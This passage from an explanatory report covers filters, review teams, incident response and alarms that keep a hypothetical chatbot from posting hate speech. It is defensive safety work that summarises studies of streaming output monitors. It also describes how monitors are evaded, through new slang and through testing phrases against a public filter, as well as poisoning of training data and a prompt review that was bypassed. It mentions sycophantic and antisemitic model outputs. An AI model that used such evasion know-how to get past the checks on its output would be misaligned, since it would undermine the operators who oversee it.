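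Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules when it has not yet enforced the ones it has. She fears that if the Commission can't act effectively on child sexual abuse material, it will struggle with disputed subjects such as disinformation. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh similarly calls for enforcement on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and says that X blocked the group's research into the problem.

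The new ban already faces the same difficulty. On the day it took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to research reported by Politico and cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services.

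## Filters that check a reply while it is being written

A reply on X appears all at once, so a developer can hold it until a filter has checked the whole text. Most private chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, so their filters must check unfinished text, or the user will read unchecked words.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Streaming* means sending each token to the user's screen as the model writes it.

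Holding a reply until it has been checked is a bigger drawback when someone is waiting to read it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, simulated replies averaging 160 tokens and used a filter that took 36 milliseconds per check. At 20 tokens a second, such a reply takes eight seconds to write. Holding a public post for the check adds 36 milliseconds to a wait that few people notice, so a bot like Wren should almost always hold its public posts. In a private chat, the user would see nothing for eight seconds instead of starting to read at once. At 160 tokens a second, that wait falls to one second, so holding short replies becomes more attractive as models get faster.

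A developer can also show each reply as it is written and withdraw it if it fails the check. This is the weakest option, because the user has already read the reply and may have taken a screenshot. Users took screenshots of many of Tay's posts before they were deleted.

### One reply, checked three ways

Suppose someone asks Wren for local news in a private chat, and Wren writes: "The council votes on the hostel tonight. Immigrants are ruining this town, according to a leaflet that police say is a hoax. The meeting starts at seven."

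The middle sentence looks like abuse until its last clause. To keep the timing simple, we treat each word as one token and assume that Wren writes 20 a second.

A filter that checks every token passes the first sentence. It may then flag "ruining" and "this", and if two flagged tokens in a row stop the reply, the user is left with "Immigrants are ruining this". Stopping there makes an accurate report look like Wren's own opinion.

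A filter that checks whole sentences holds each one back until it passes. The first sentence appears after about 0.4 seconds and the second after 1.1. Because the filter reads the claim together with the words "police say is a hoax", it has a good chance of letting the sentence through. A filter that waits for the whole reply has more information, but the user sees nothing for 1.4 seconds.

The sentence filter would be more likely to make a mistake if Wren had written, "Immigrants are ruining this town. That's what a leaflet says, and police say it is a hoax." It would judge the first sentence before the correction appeared, and only the whole-reply filter would check both sentences before deciding. If Wren had written, "Immigrants are ruining this town. Drive them out," any of the filters should stop it, but only the token filter would leave a few words of abuse on the screen.

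### Stopping at a word

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a token filter called the Streaming Content Monitor. It reads the user's message and then each token of the reply as it arrives. To train it, they had to label about 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies, marking which words in the harmful replies were harmful.

The researchers automated the labelling. A language model marked each sentence as harmful or harmless, and software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful words. This method is crude, since it would mark "town" as harmful in "drive immigrants out of this town", but it produced a better filter than asking a language model which words to delete. The researchers also trained the monitor to predict whether the complete reply would be harmful, so that its score for an early word reflects what tends to follow.

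The monitor stops a reply once it has flagged four tokens, adjacent or not. The 1.5-billion-parameter version caught about 98% of harmful replies and wrongly stopped about 2% of harmless ones. On average, the monitor stopped a harmful reply after 18% of its tokens. Harmful replies in the collection averaged about 416 words, so a user might have read around 75 words by then, though many of them could be a harmless introduction. Li and colleagues do not report the delay in milliseconds.

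These results are probably better than the monitor would achieve in real use, because the test replies came from the same collection as the training replies. Blocking a reply once its running total reaches four flags could also cause more false blocks in long replies, which give the monitor more chances to make a mistake.

The experiment is good evidence for training on unfinished text. An ordinary classifier with 7 billion parameters, trained on complete replies, wrongly flagged 7% of harmless replies when it read them whole, but 37% when it checked them after every token. The monitor of the same size, trained on unfinished text, wrongly stopped only 2%.

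An operator can change how many flags are needed to stop a reply, with no retraining. When one flag was enough, the monitor caught about 99% of harmful replies, but about 16% of the replies it stopped were harmless. Raising the requirement, to as many as ten flags, reduced the harmless share to about 2% but also reduced the share of harmful replies caught to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low number for children's services and a higher one for customer service. An operator could also lower the number for a few hours during an attack by trolls.

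One of their examples is the reverse of the hostel sentence. A reply about poaching first calls it illegal and damaging to local communities, then says "However" and gives a step-by-step guide. Through training, the monitor became sensitive to such turning points. A filter that became less strict whenever a reply condemned something would miss the guide.

Alibaba's Qwen team put more work into finding the point at which a reply becomes harmful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a streaming filter in which one underlying model has two outputs, called heads. One head classifies the user's message once it is complete, so the developer can refuse the request before the chatbot writes anything. The other classifies each token of the reply. Both use the labels "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial", and the developer decides whether to block controversial text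 (strict mode) or allow it (loose mode).

To label a harmful training reply, the researchers cut it off after each token and had several language models continue it. They looked for the earliest token after which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. Because some models continue even an innocent opening in a harmful way, the researchers also required a large model, given only the text up to that token, to classify it as already unsafe. They then labelled that token and everything after it as harmful.

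The filter stops a reply when it flags two tokens in a row, so a single error doesn't end a conversation. Human annotators had marked the sentence where harm began in 813 replies, and the filter's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. It did worse on replies that included the model's written reasoning, detecting the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

Zhao and colleagues report most of their other results as *F1*, a score that combines two measures. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

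F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a filter catches 80 of 100 harmful replies and also flags 20 harmless ones, its precision and recall are both 80%, and so is its F1. On English replies, the streaming filter with 8 billion parameters had an average F1 of 81.1, against 83.9 for a version that reads the whole reply. Judging unfinished text therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on these tests, although precision would be lower on a service where harmful replies are rare.

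The team also tested having the chatbot retry instead of cutting its reply short. The software held back 40 tokens at a time, and when the filter flagged something, the chatbot went back and rewrote it, up to five times. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, according to an automated judge. Users would have waited for an extra 70 tokens on average, or 3.5 seconds at 20 tokens a second. That delay is noticeable, but Wren's user would not have seen the broken sentence about immigrants.

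### Predicting where a reply is heading

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamGuard, a filter that scores an unfinished reply by what is likely to come next. For example, the words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain no instructions, but a reply that begins this way will probably become harmful. Like the Qwen filter, StreamGuard reads the user's message and each token of the reply, and stops the reply after two flags in a row.

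Its training labels are averages. For each unfinished reply, four language models each wrote four continuations, and the whole-reply version of Qwen3Guard scored every completed text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The label is the mean of the 16 scores:

label = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

If 12 continuations score 1 and the other 4 score 0, the label is 0.75. A neutral opening such as "The" gets a low label even if the original reply was harmful, because most of its other possible continuations are harmless.

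The largest StreamGuard model flagged 92.6% of the 813 harmful replies from the Qwen tests by the end of the marked sentence. It flagged 2.5% late and missed 4.9%. Kavumba and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen filter in strict mode under the same rules, and it flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. They also tested both on harmless replies that share wording with dangerous requests. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of these and the Qwen filter 4.6%, so StreamGuard's lead did not come from flagging more harmless replies.

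The filter is easy to make stricter. When the researchers labelled each opening by its worst continuation instead of the average, the filter raised the alarm in time in 95.1% of cases, but false blocks rose to 6.8%. Labelling by the best continuation reduced timely alarms to 82.5% and false blocks to 4.1%.

In 91% of the 813 replies, the harm began in the first sentence. The test is therefore good evidence about replies that are bad from the start, but much weaker evidence about those that turn bad later, like the one about poaching. The continuations also came from general-purpose models. If Wren nearly always corrected false claims but those models often repeated them, StreamGuard would predict the wrong ending.

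The developer could reduce this problem by instructing Wren to name the source of a claim before repeating it. In the sentence "According to a leaflet that police say is a hoax, immigrants are ruining this town", the filter receives the warning before the abuse. Nobody has tested this on these filters, but trying it would take little effort.

A token filter also has to work faster than the chatbot writes, or harmful words will reach the screen before the filter has judged them. StreamGuard took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, depending on its size. A chatbot with 8 billion parameters wrote a token every 9.8 milliseconds on the same type of hardware, so the largest version of StreamGuard only just kept up. A 70-billion-parameter chatbot took 99 milliseconds per token, which left plenty of time.

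### Waiting for the end of the sentence

Yu and colleagues designed SentGuard to check a reply one sentence at a time. It processes the user's question and the reply so far, including the new sentence, and stops the reply if it classifies the text as unsafe. The user sees each sentence only after it has passed.

The researchers trained the filter on 62,000 full and partial conversations, each labelled for how much danger was visible by its end. They took many of the partial ones from around the sentence where harm first appeared. On one public test, a version trained only on complete replies caught 61% of harmful replies within two sentences, and adding the partial ones raised this to 89%.

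The checks add little delay because the chatbot keeps writing while the filter works. In the simulation, the software split each reply at punctuation into 16 pieces of about ten tokens. At 20 tokens a second, the chatbot takes half a second to write a piece, and the filter takes 36 milliseconds to check the previous one, so only the final check delays the end of the reply. If the chatbot paused for every check, the total delay would be 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the chatbot writes slightly faster than the filter can check, and the delay grows to about 100 milliseconds.

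The user has to wait for the first piece, but at 20 tokens a second that takes about half a second, which most people would barely notice. Ten tokens is also shorter than many sentences. If the software treats a comma as the end of a piece, it would judge "Immigrants are ruining this town" without the rest of the sentence and lose most of its advantage over a token filter.

Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful replies within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless ones. The rate of wrong flags ranged from 4.5% to 15.2% depending on the set. SentGuard checked between 5% and 27% of a harmful reply before stopping it, and the user would have seen less than that because the software was still holding back the last piece.

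However, the researchers counted the two sentences from the start of the reply, not from where the harm began. SentGuard also reads the question, so a hostile question could lead it to flag a harmless opening sentence. If the reply later became harmful, the measure would count this as early detection, which may partly explain how SentGuard could stop replies after only 5% of their text.

Yu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a large commercial model, without special training for the task. Averaged over the five sets, it caught 66% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. SentGuard, which has only 4 billion parameters, did better on both counts.

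### Which results can be compared

The headline figures look similar, but each team counted something different.

| Filter | Stops a reply after | Main result | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Four flagged tokens in total | Catches about 98% of harmful replies | About 2%, on its own collection |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | Two flagged tokens in a row | First flag is in the marked sentence in about 86% of replies | 4.6%, on replies with misleading wording |
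| StreamGuard | Two flagged tokens in a row | Flags 92.6% by the end of the marked sentence | 4.5%, on the same replies |
| SentGuard | One failed sentence | Flags 90.5% within the first two sentences | 7.4%, averaged over five test sets |

StreamGuard beats the Qwen filter by 2.7 points when both are scored under the same rule. The gap in the table is larger, at nearly seven points, because Zhao and colleagues counted only flags inside the marked sentence, while Kavumba and colleagues also accepted earlier ones.

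Yu and colleagues tested both SentGuard and the Qwen filter. On the four test sets made by other researchers, SentGuard caught an average of 91% of harmful replies within two sentences, and the Qwen filter caught 78%. Both had a false-block rate of about 8%. This is reasonable evidence for checking by sentence, though SentGuard's developers ran the comparison and the two filters were also trained on different data.

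Nobody has tested the Streaming Content Monitor on the same material as the other three filters, so its low false-block rate doesn't show that it is the most accurate. Small differences between papers also mean little. Yu and colleagues measured a false-block rate of 3.8% for the Qwen filter, while Kavumba and colleagues measured 4.6% for the same filter on what appears to be the same set of misleadingly worded replies.

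### Slang, quotation and missing context

The test replies mostly came from language models answering a single user. Posts on a social platform are harder to judge, and there is much less evidence about how well these filters work on them.

New slang is hard to catch because other models supply most of the filters' training labels. Qwen models voted on the labels for Qwen3Guard, which then scored the continuations for StreamGuard. If none of these models recognizes "kettle" as a slur used by trolls, they will label Wren's worst replies as harmless, and each new filter will learn the same mistake. The rest of a sentence sometimes reveals the meaning, as in "send the kettles back to their own country", but "another kettle moved in next door" would probably pass. Zhao and colleagues warn that paraphrase and disguised wording may get past their filter, and SimSimi's developers had a similar problem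 with misspellings. None of the four papers measures how often a filter misses a slur invented after its training.

The smallest Qwen streaming filter had an F1 of 91.1 on English prompts in one multilingual test, but averaged only 61.5 across 30 less common languages. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 92.6 and 81.9, so a developer with many users outside the major languages should use the larger filter. Its gap between English and other languages was much smaller in a separate test on replies, where it scored 76.6 in English and averaged 74.3 in eight other languages.

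Those averages may still overstate how well the filter works. Zhao and colleagues say it supports 119 languages, but Chinese and English made up almost half of the training data for the whole-reply version, and the team translated existing material into 15 more languages. Translated English insults are unlikely to include the ones people use in Jakarta or Lagos.

A filter may wrongly flag a reply that quotes hate speech to report or condemn it, because the quotation contains the same words as the original abuse. The closest evidence on how often this happens is the test on harmless replies with misleading wording, where the better filters wrongly flagged about one in 22. But that description would also cover a reply about how to kill a frozen computer program, which is much easier to judge than one that repeats a slur, so the error rate for quoted abuse could be a good deal higher.

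Developers also disagree about whether a bot should ever repeat a slur. The Qwen filter lets developers choose between a strict and a loose mode. On prompts from a test set with strict rules, its largest version scored 85.7 in strict mode and 75.5 in loose mode. On a more permissive set from OpenAI, it scored 74.0 in strict mode and 80.3 in loose mode. The right setting depends on the service, and a news bot would probably want the loose one.

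A filter can have a low overall false-block rate but still block many harmless replies written in a particular dialect. As an invented example, suppose 5% of a bot's harmless replies are in that dialect, and the filter blocks 30% of those but only 3% of the rest. The overall false-block rate would be 4.35%, about the same as the published figures. Zhao and colleagues warn that their filter may flag some demographic, linguistic and cultural groups too often, because its training labels reflect the biases of their sources, but they don't measure this. A developer could test for it by writing the same harmless messages in standard English and in the dialect, then comparing how often the filter blocks each version. The risk is greater for a bot that copies its users' style, as Grok was instructed to do in July 2025.

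A reply's meaning can also depend on the thread, as it did with Luda's "I really hate them". A filter that reads only the last message and Wren's answer could easily pass "They belong back in the cupboard", even in the thread where trolls call immigrants "kettles".

Giving the filter the whole thread should help, and need not make it too slow. Kavumba and colleagues timed StreamGuard with more than 1,000 tokens of earlier text, enough for a fairly long thread. It is less clear that the filter would interpret the thread correctly, since an argument among six strangers differs from the conversations in its training data. Zhao and colleagues also say that their streaming filter is less reliable on ambiguous phrases near the start of a reply, when it has little context.

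### Updating a filter after release

A developer can correct any of these filters without changing the chatbot, as with BlenderBot 3's classifier. Li and colleagues point out that this also suits a company that rents its chatbot from another developer and can't retrain it.

Wren's operator could start with changes that need no training, such as lowering the number of flags needed to stop a reply or switching from loose to strict mode. These take effect at once but cause more false blocks on every subject. Neither would help much with "kettle" if the filter gives the word a very low score.

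To teach the filter the slur, Wren's operator would need both posts that use "kettle" as a slur and posts about boiling water. Zhao and colleagues similarly trained Qwen3Guard on matched pairs, such as a request for how to make a bomb and one for how to make a cake, so that it wouldn't treat the word "make" as dangerous. The training can take little computing power. Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on a single graphics processor by adjusting a small set of added weights.

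The operator should then compare the old and new filters on a fixed set of messages unrelated to kettles. BlenderBot 3's retrained filter improved greatly on public conversations but got worse at difficult messages, and an operator who tested only the new slur would miss a decline like that. Keeping the labels also helps. Kavumba and colleagues reused theirs to train filters built on different underlying models, and the best of these missed only 3.5% of the 813 harmful replies.

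The four papers explain how to build a filter, but none studies one over months of use on a platform where the slang keeps changing.

Trolls can also prepare for an update if they have a copy of the filter. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, so researchers can check the company's claims about it, but trolls can also test phrases on their own computers and post only those that pass. An operator that uses a public filter should therefore add a private one trained on recent posts from its own platform.

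## Human intervention teams

A filter can learn that an ordinary word such as "kettle" has become a slur only after somebody has noticed the new meaning and labelled examples of it. People can read the whole thread, look at what the same accounts post elsewhere and recognise a joke. They can also make decisions that a classifier can't, such as whether one evening of bad posts justifies switching the bot off.

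Human moderators are much slower than automated filters. SentGuard checks a piece of text in 36 milliseconds. In an audit of Twitter, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) assumed that a moderator gets through 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds. That is a thousand times as long, so people can't check each reply from a busy bot before it appears.

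### Four jobs

Wren's reviewers read flagged replies, decide whether each one breaks the rules, and delete it if it does. Because they see one reply at a time, several of them could each dismiss "kettle" as an odd word choice. An analyst who compares many cases and follows the forums where trolls organise has a better chance of spotting the pattern. Microsoft needed such an analyst on the evening the instructions for Tay appeared on 4chan.

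An on-call engineer can block a word, switch off search, roll back the service or pause it, but somebody must have the authority to order this. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), written by an open project under the standards body OASIS, makes an incident commander accountable for the decision to take a model offline and an engineer responsible for carrying it out. The commander consults the lawyers and informs the communications staff.

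That arrangement can cause a delay if the commander is asleep. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes an imaginary case in which a model starts giving unrelated answers after 1 am. Once users have marked more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, the software cuts off all but essential customers. By 5 am the team has concluded that the service has been hacked. The chief executive and the head of security are in bed, so the team leader checks the written plan and orders a full shutdown without them. Grok's fault of July 2025 also began at night, but xAI has not said whether anyone on duty then could have stopped the bot.

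The 3% trigger would not suit every chatbot. Users flagged only about 0.1% of BlenderBot 3's messages as inappropriate, so even a tenfold rise would not have set it off. Trolls could also set it off by complaining about good replies. Wren's operator would do better to compare complaints with their normal rate and give less weight to new accounts.

O'Brien and colleagues also mention the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. Similarly, any of Wren's reviewers could be allowed to pause the bot for 15 minutes while they try to reach the commander, since a mistaken pause would do little harm.

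### How a case reaches the team

Most of the team's cases will probably come from filters, which are better at ranking messages by likely harm than at classifying them as harmful or harmless. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets for Tonneau and colleagues, a representative sample of one day in September 2022. No classifier they tried could remove most of the hateful tweets without also removing many harmless ones. But the 3.2% of tweets that the best classifiers scored highest included about half of the hateful ones.

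Hateful tweets made up 0.29% of the total, so a moderator reading at random would find about one in every 345. Among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, roughly one in 22 was hateful. Wren's reviewers should therefore start with the highest scores, but a tweet containing a new slur that the filter doesn't know may score too low for them to ever reach it.

User reports can fill some of this gap, because people targeted by a slur often learn the slur before the operator does. But these reports are incomplete. BlenderBot 3's users flagged at most one in twenty of its inappropriate messages. Random sampling doesn't depend on user reports, but it is slow to reveal a rare fault. If one reply in 1,000 is bad, a daily sample of 200 replies has only an 18% chance of including a bad one.

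A sudden change in a word's frequency is often the quickest signal, and the software can detect it regardless of the word's meaning. When Wren's use of "kettle" jumps, the cause may be a slur or a product recall. A reviewer can usually tell which within a few minutes by reading twenty of the replies.

O'Brien and colleagues warn of *alert fatigue*, in which staff who have seen many false alarms stop treating alarms as urgent. They suggest grading the alerts and setting a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering output, and a high one for shutdown.

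### From blocking one user to shutting down

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible corrections into five classes. They had catastrophic risks in mind, such as help with biological weapons, but the classes also apply to a bot that has learned a slur. The table applies them to Wren.

| Class of correction | Example for Wren | Main cost | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict certain users | Ignore tags from the trolls' accounts | Some honest users lose access, and trolls open new accounts | A way to identify accounts and hear appeals |
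| Limit how often people can use it | Cap replies per account or per hour | Honest users wait or get no answer | Limits that staff can change at once |
| Restrict features | Block "kettle", or read fewer earlier posts | False blocks and less relevant replies | A filter and a context setting separate from the model |
| Restrict uses | Switch off search, or answer only in private chats | Out-of-date answers, or no public replies | A separate switch for each function |
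| Shut down | Take Wren offline | Everyone loses the service | A tested off switch and someone allowed to use it |

A cap reduces the number of bad replies but not their share, so it mainly gives people more time to respond. If the slur comes from the thread, having Wren read fewer earlier posts could help more, because it would have fewer examples to copy.

Shutdown is the most reliable way to stop the output, but it becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew Tay, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, before many other products relied on either. They fear that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model that many customers have built into their software. They recommend agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as an earlier model, and writing the right to restrict service into contracts.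 An entertainment bot needs a fallback less than a model used by a hospital does, so its operator has less excuse to delay a shutdown.

Newer guidance explains in more detail how to match the correction to the system. The Coalition for Secure AI advises resetting the memory of a bot that stores notes and quarantining the sources of one that uses retrieval. Japan's AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends isolating the smallest faulty part, for instance by switching to another version of the model or cutting off one outside service. It warns that operators who can't see inside a system tend to shut down more of it than necessary.

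This is good advice for a company's internal planning software. But if a bot posts in public and the cause of a problem isn't obvious within a few minutes, its operator should pause it first, then look for a narrower fix that would let it resume posting.

The Coalition for Secure AI also wants staff to copy the evidence before they contain a fault. Copying it by hand would delay containment, but software that continuously saves each prompt, reply, retrieved post and model version would avoid this. The framework recommends discussing an imagined incident every quarter, and holding technical drills in which the team measures its response times.

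It is unclear how many companies do any of this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists written plans for AI incidents as something organisations could develop. Its suggestions include freezing the systems that retrain a model and returning to a version known to be safe. A learning chatbot's retraining should be frozen early, because the trolls' messages may otherwise enter the next training batch while staff are dealing with the current one.

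### How well reviewers judge

Reviewers often disagree about hate speech. The people who labelled tweets for Tonneau and colleagues had a kappa score of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed most about the most extreme tweets, so a team can be more confident about removing a call for violence than a mean joke.

*Venire* (Koshy, 2024) reports that volunteer moderators also disagree at "modest, but concerning rates", and that short-staffed teams leave most decisions to one person. The system it describes uses machine learning to pick cases for a panel to review, and it made decisions more consistent in tests. For Wren, a second opinion is worth the time when the decision sets a rule, such as whether to treat "kettle" as a slur. It is rarely worth delaying the removal of a single reply to get one, because the operator can easily restore the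 reply.

Tonneau and colleagues cite a figure of 600–800 items a day per moderator at large platforms. An eight-hour shift without breaks would allow 36 to 48 seconds for each item. A reviewer can recognise a familiar insult in that time but will struggle to read a long thread and work out what "they" refers to.

Showing reviewers the filter's verdict may save time, but it can also mislead them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. How strong this bias is seems to depend on the task, the screen's design and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

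*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to moderation, in which 450 people were asked to report illegal posts in a simulated feed. Some saw an AI's suggestion of one legal category with a reason, some saw its arguments for and against several categories, and the rest had no help. People given a single suggestion decided faster when it was correct. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen arguments for and against chose the right category more often than those given a single suggestion. The participants were ordinary users applying German criminal law, so trained moderators might be less likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

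Expertise does not remove the problem, however. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-assisted judgements of the share of tumour cells in samples. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 cases, about 7%, and a wrong one to a correct one in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

Making corrections laborious also seems to be a mistake. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. If Wren's reviewers have to fill in a long form whenever they overrule the filter, some will probably stop overruling it. Overruling it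 should take one click, and someone else can write the explanation.

AI assistance can still help reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant for checking court files raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by about 26%. Checking whether a file contains a required document is a more clear-cut task than judging an insult, which may explain the better result. A sensible compromise for Wren is to order the queue by the filter's score but hide its verdict until the reviewer has decided. The operator could then study the cases where the filter and the reviewer disagreed.

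### Fatigue, distress and language

Ordering the queue by score makes reviewers more useful, but it also makes their work more unpleasant because they read more hateful content. In the Twitter figures, the top 3.2% contains hateful tweets at about 15 times the normal rate.

*Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (2024) summarises interviews with 16 Reddit moderators, who said that an automatic tool took over menial tasks and protected them from emotional labour, but also created new problems. O'Brien and colleagues describe burnout among computer security analysts, which researchers have linked to information overload, high staff turnover, poor performance and mental health difficulties. Neither source measures the psychological harm of reading abusive chatbot replies, but an operator still has good reason to limit the hours anyone spends on the worst material.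 The operator could test for fatigue by placing similar cases with known answers early and late in a shift.

A team also can't review a language that nobody on it reads. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators reviewed the highest-ranked tweets first, using Twitter's reported staff numbers. The system spared English, French and German users a meaningful share of the hateful content, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated". About 1,000 moderators were enough to greatly reduce hateful content in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many, partly because the classifiers performed worse in Arabic.

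This gap is easy to overlook with chatbots, because a model may converse in dozens of languages on its first day. Wren's operator could release the chatbot only in languages that both the filter and the team can handle, and add others as it hires people who speak them.

### What platforms report about their staff

Large platforms publish some figures on moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports in a common format, due in February 2026. The largest platforms must report twice a year. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the format covers the number of moderators, median response times to official orders, and the accuracy of automated tools.

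All of this concerns what users post. It doesn't include how many people, if any, check a chatbot's replies, so it is at best a rough guide to what a chatbot team could manage.

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content before any person had reviewed it. That leaves about 7 million items for people, or some 38,000 a day, in addition to everything they reviewed and left online. TikTok says that 97.6% of the automated decisions later proved accurate. If that rate applied to all of them, about 2.5 million were wrong. The accuracy rate also excludes violations the software missed, because it covers only content the software acted on.

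INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, compared earlier reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that few moderators covered the smaller languages. It also complained that X's report didn't connect the number of hate-speech complaints with the number of posts removed.

Targets for how quickly moderators review posts are poorly suited to chatbots. A team meeting the 24-hour average that X promised Ofcom could easily have opened its first report about Grok's antisemitic replies of July 2025 after the bot was offline.

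### Approving changes instead of replies

No company is likely to pay people to read every reply from a bot as busy as Grok, but a person can approve the changes that affect every reply, because there are far fewer of them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that organisations name who reviews model updates and track versions of their prompts.

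Prompt changes are the easiest to approve because a reviewer can read every altered line in a few minutes. The software should block a new prompt until a second person has approved it, since a written rule isn't enough: someone at xAI got around the review process in May 2025. The approval should cover the complete text the model will receive, including any lines added by code, as happened in xAI's July fault.

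Training batches are too large to read in full, and random sampling works only against common problems. In the main experiment by Hilel and colleagues, a tenth of the rated replies came from the attacker, so a reviewer who read 50 at random would almost certainly see at least one, but might not find it suspicious. But if trolls planted 250 posts among 10 million, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have only about a 2.5% chance of seeing one. Reviewers would do better to look at what has changed since the last batch, such as words that have suddenly become common or accounts that supplied unusually many ratings.

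The Coalition for Secure AI advises developers to track which user messages enter the training data. If a human reviewer misses posts from trolls, the developer can still find the batch that contained them and retrain the chatbot without it.

The person who approves a release needs to judge how the new model behaves and have the power to block the release. Human approval failed with ChatGPT's sycophantic update because the update was released despite expert testers' doubts. The approval process would have worked better if those doubts had automatically delayed the update until someone investigated them.

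Approval therefore answers the objection for updates that change the bot for everyone. It does not stop a slur that Wren picks up from a thread, a search or a stored note, because none of these involves an update to approve. In these cases the operator still depends on filters, alarms and a team that can pause the bot quickly.

An approval rule can also slow the response to an emergency if the engineer needs a second signature to undo a bad update at 3 am. The operator can avoid this by letting the engineer return to any recently approved version without a second signature. Redeploying the faulty version should require a new approval, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends for restoring service after an incident.

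## Speed against safety: a worked example

Wren's operator has to decide how much to spend on a better filter, how many reviewers to hire and how readily to switch the bot off. Some arithmetic helps, even with invented numbers. Suppose Wren writes 10,000 replies an hour. Normally 0.01% of them are harmful, which is one an hour. After a fault, such as a bad update, 2% are harmful, or 200 an hour. The filter catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. (Published filters mostly catch more, but also block more harmless replies.)

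The number of harmful replies that reach the public is:

published harm = replies per hour × harmful share × miss rate × hours

If the fault lasts 16 hours, as Grok's did in July 2025, Wren publishes 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 16 = 640 harmful replies. Without the filter it publishes 3,200. If the filter is on and the operator stops the bot after 30 minutes, it publishes 20.

Halving the filter's miss rate reduces the number of harmful replies that get through as much as halving the length of the fault, but the length is often easier to reduce. To let through only 20 harmful replies in a 16-hour fault without shortening the fault, the operator would need a filter that caught 99.4% of harmful replies.

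### Why most flags are wrong

The same filter looks very different in a normal hour and during the fault.

| | Normal hour | Hour during the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies written | 1 | 200 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 0.8 | 160 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 100 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.8% | 62% |
| Harmful replies published | 0.2 | 40 |

In a normal hour, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless replies produces about 100 false flags for every harmful reply.

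Suppose people check every flag and release the replies that the filter blocked by mistake. At one minute a flag, three reviewers can check 180 an hour, which is enough for the normal 101. During the fault they get 258 an hour, so the queue grows by 78 an hour and reaches about 1,250 after 16 hours. Clearing it would take nearly 16 more hours, because new flags keep arriving. The operator would need five reviewers to keep up during the fault. If the filter wrongly blocked 4.5% of harmless replies, the operator would need eight on an ordinary day.

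The filter has already blocked every reply in the queue, so the queue mostly affects users whose harmless replies are stuck in it. The public sees the 40 harmful replies an hour that the filter missed, which never enter the queue. Reviewers now find that more than half of the flags are correct, up from almost none. This increase is a strong warning if someone is tracking the proportion of correct flags.

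### An alarm that adds up evidence

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to keep count in 1954. His method, *CUSUM* (short for cumulative sum), maintains a running score W, which starts at zero. After each observation x, the software updates the score:

new W = max(0, old W + log(f₁(x) / f₀(x)))

Here f₀(x) is the probability of observing x in normal operation, and f₁(x) is the probability of observing it during the fault. The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold, b. Normal observations mostly lower W, but it can't go below zero, so months of normal operation don't delay the alarm when a fault begins.

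We first assume that the operator can tell at once whether each reply is harmful. A harmful reply is 200 times as likely during the fault, so it adds the natural logarithm of 200, or 5.3. A harmless reply is slightly less likely during the fault, so it subtracts 0.02.

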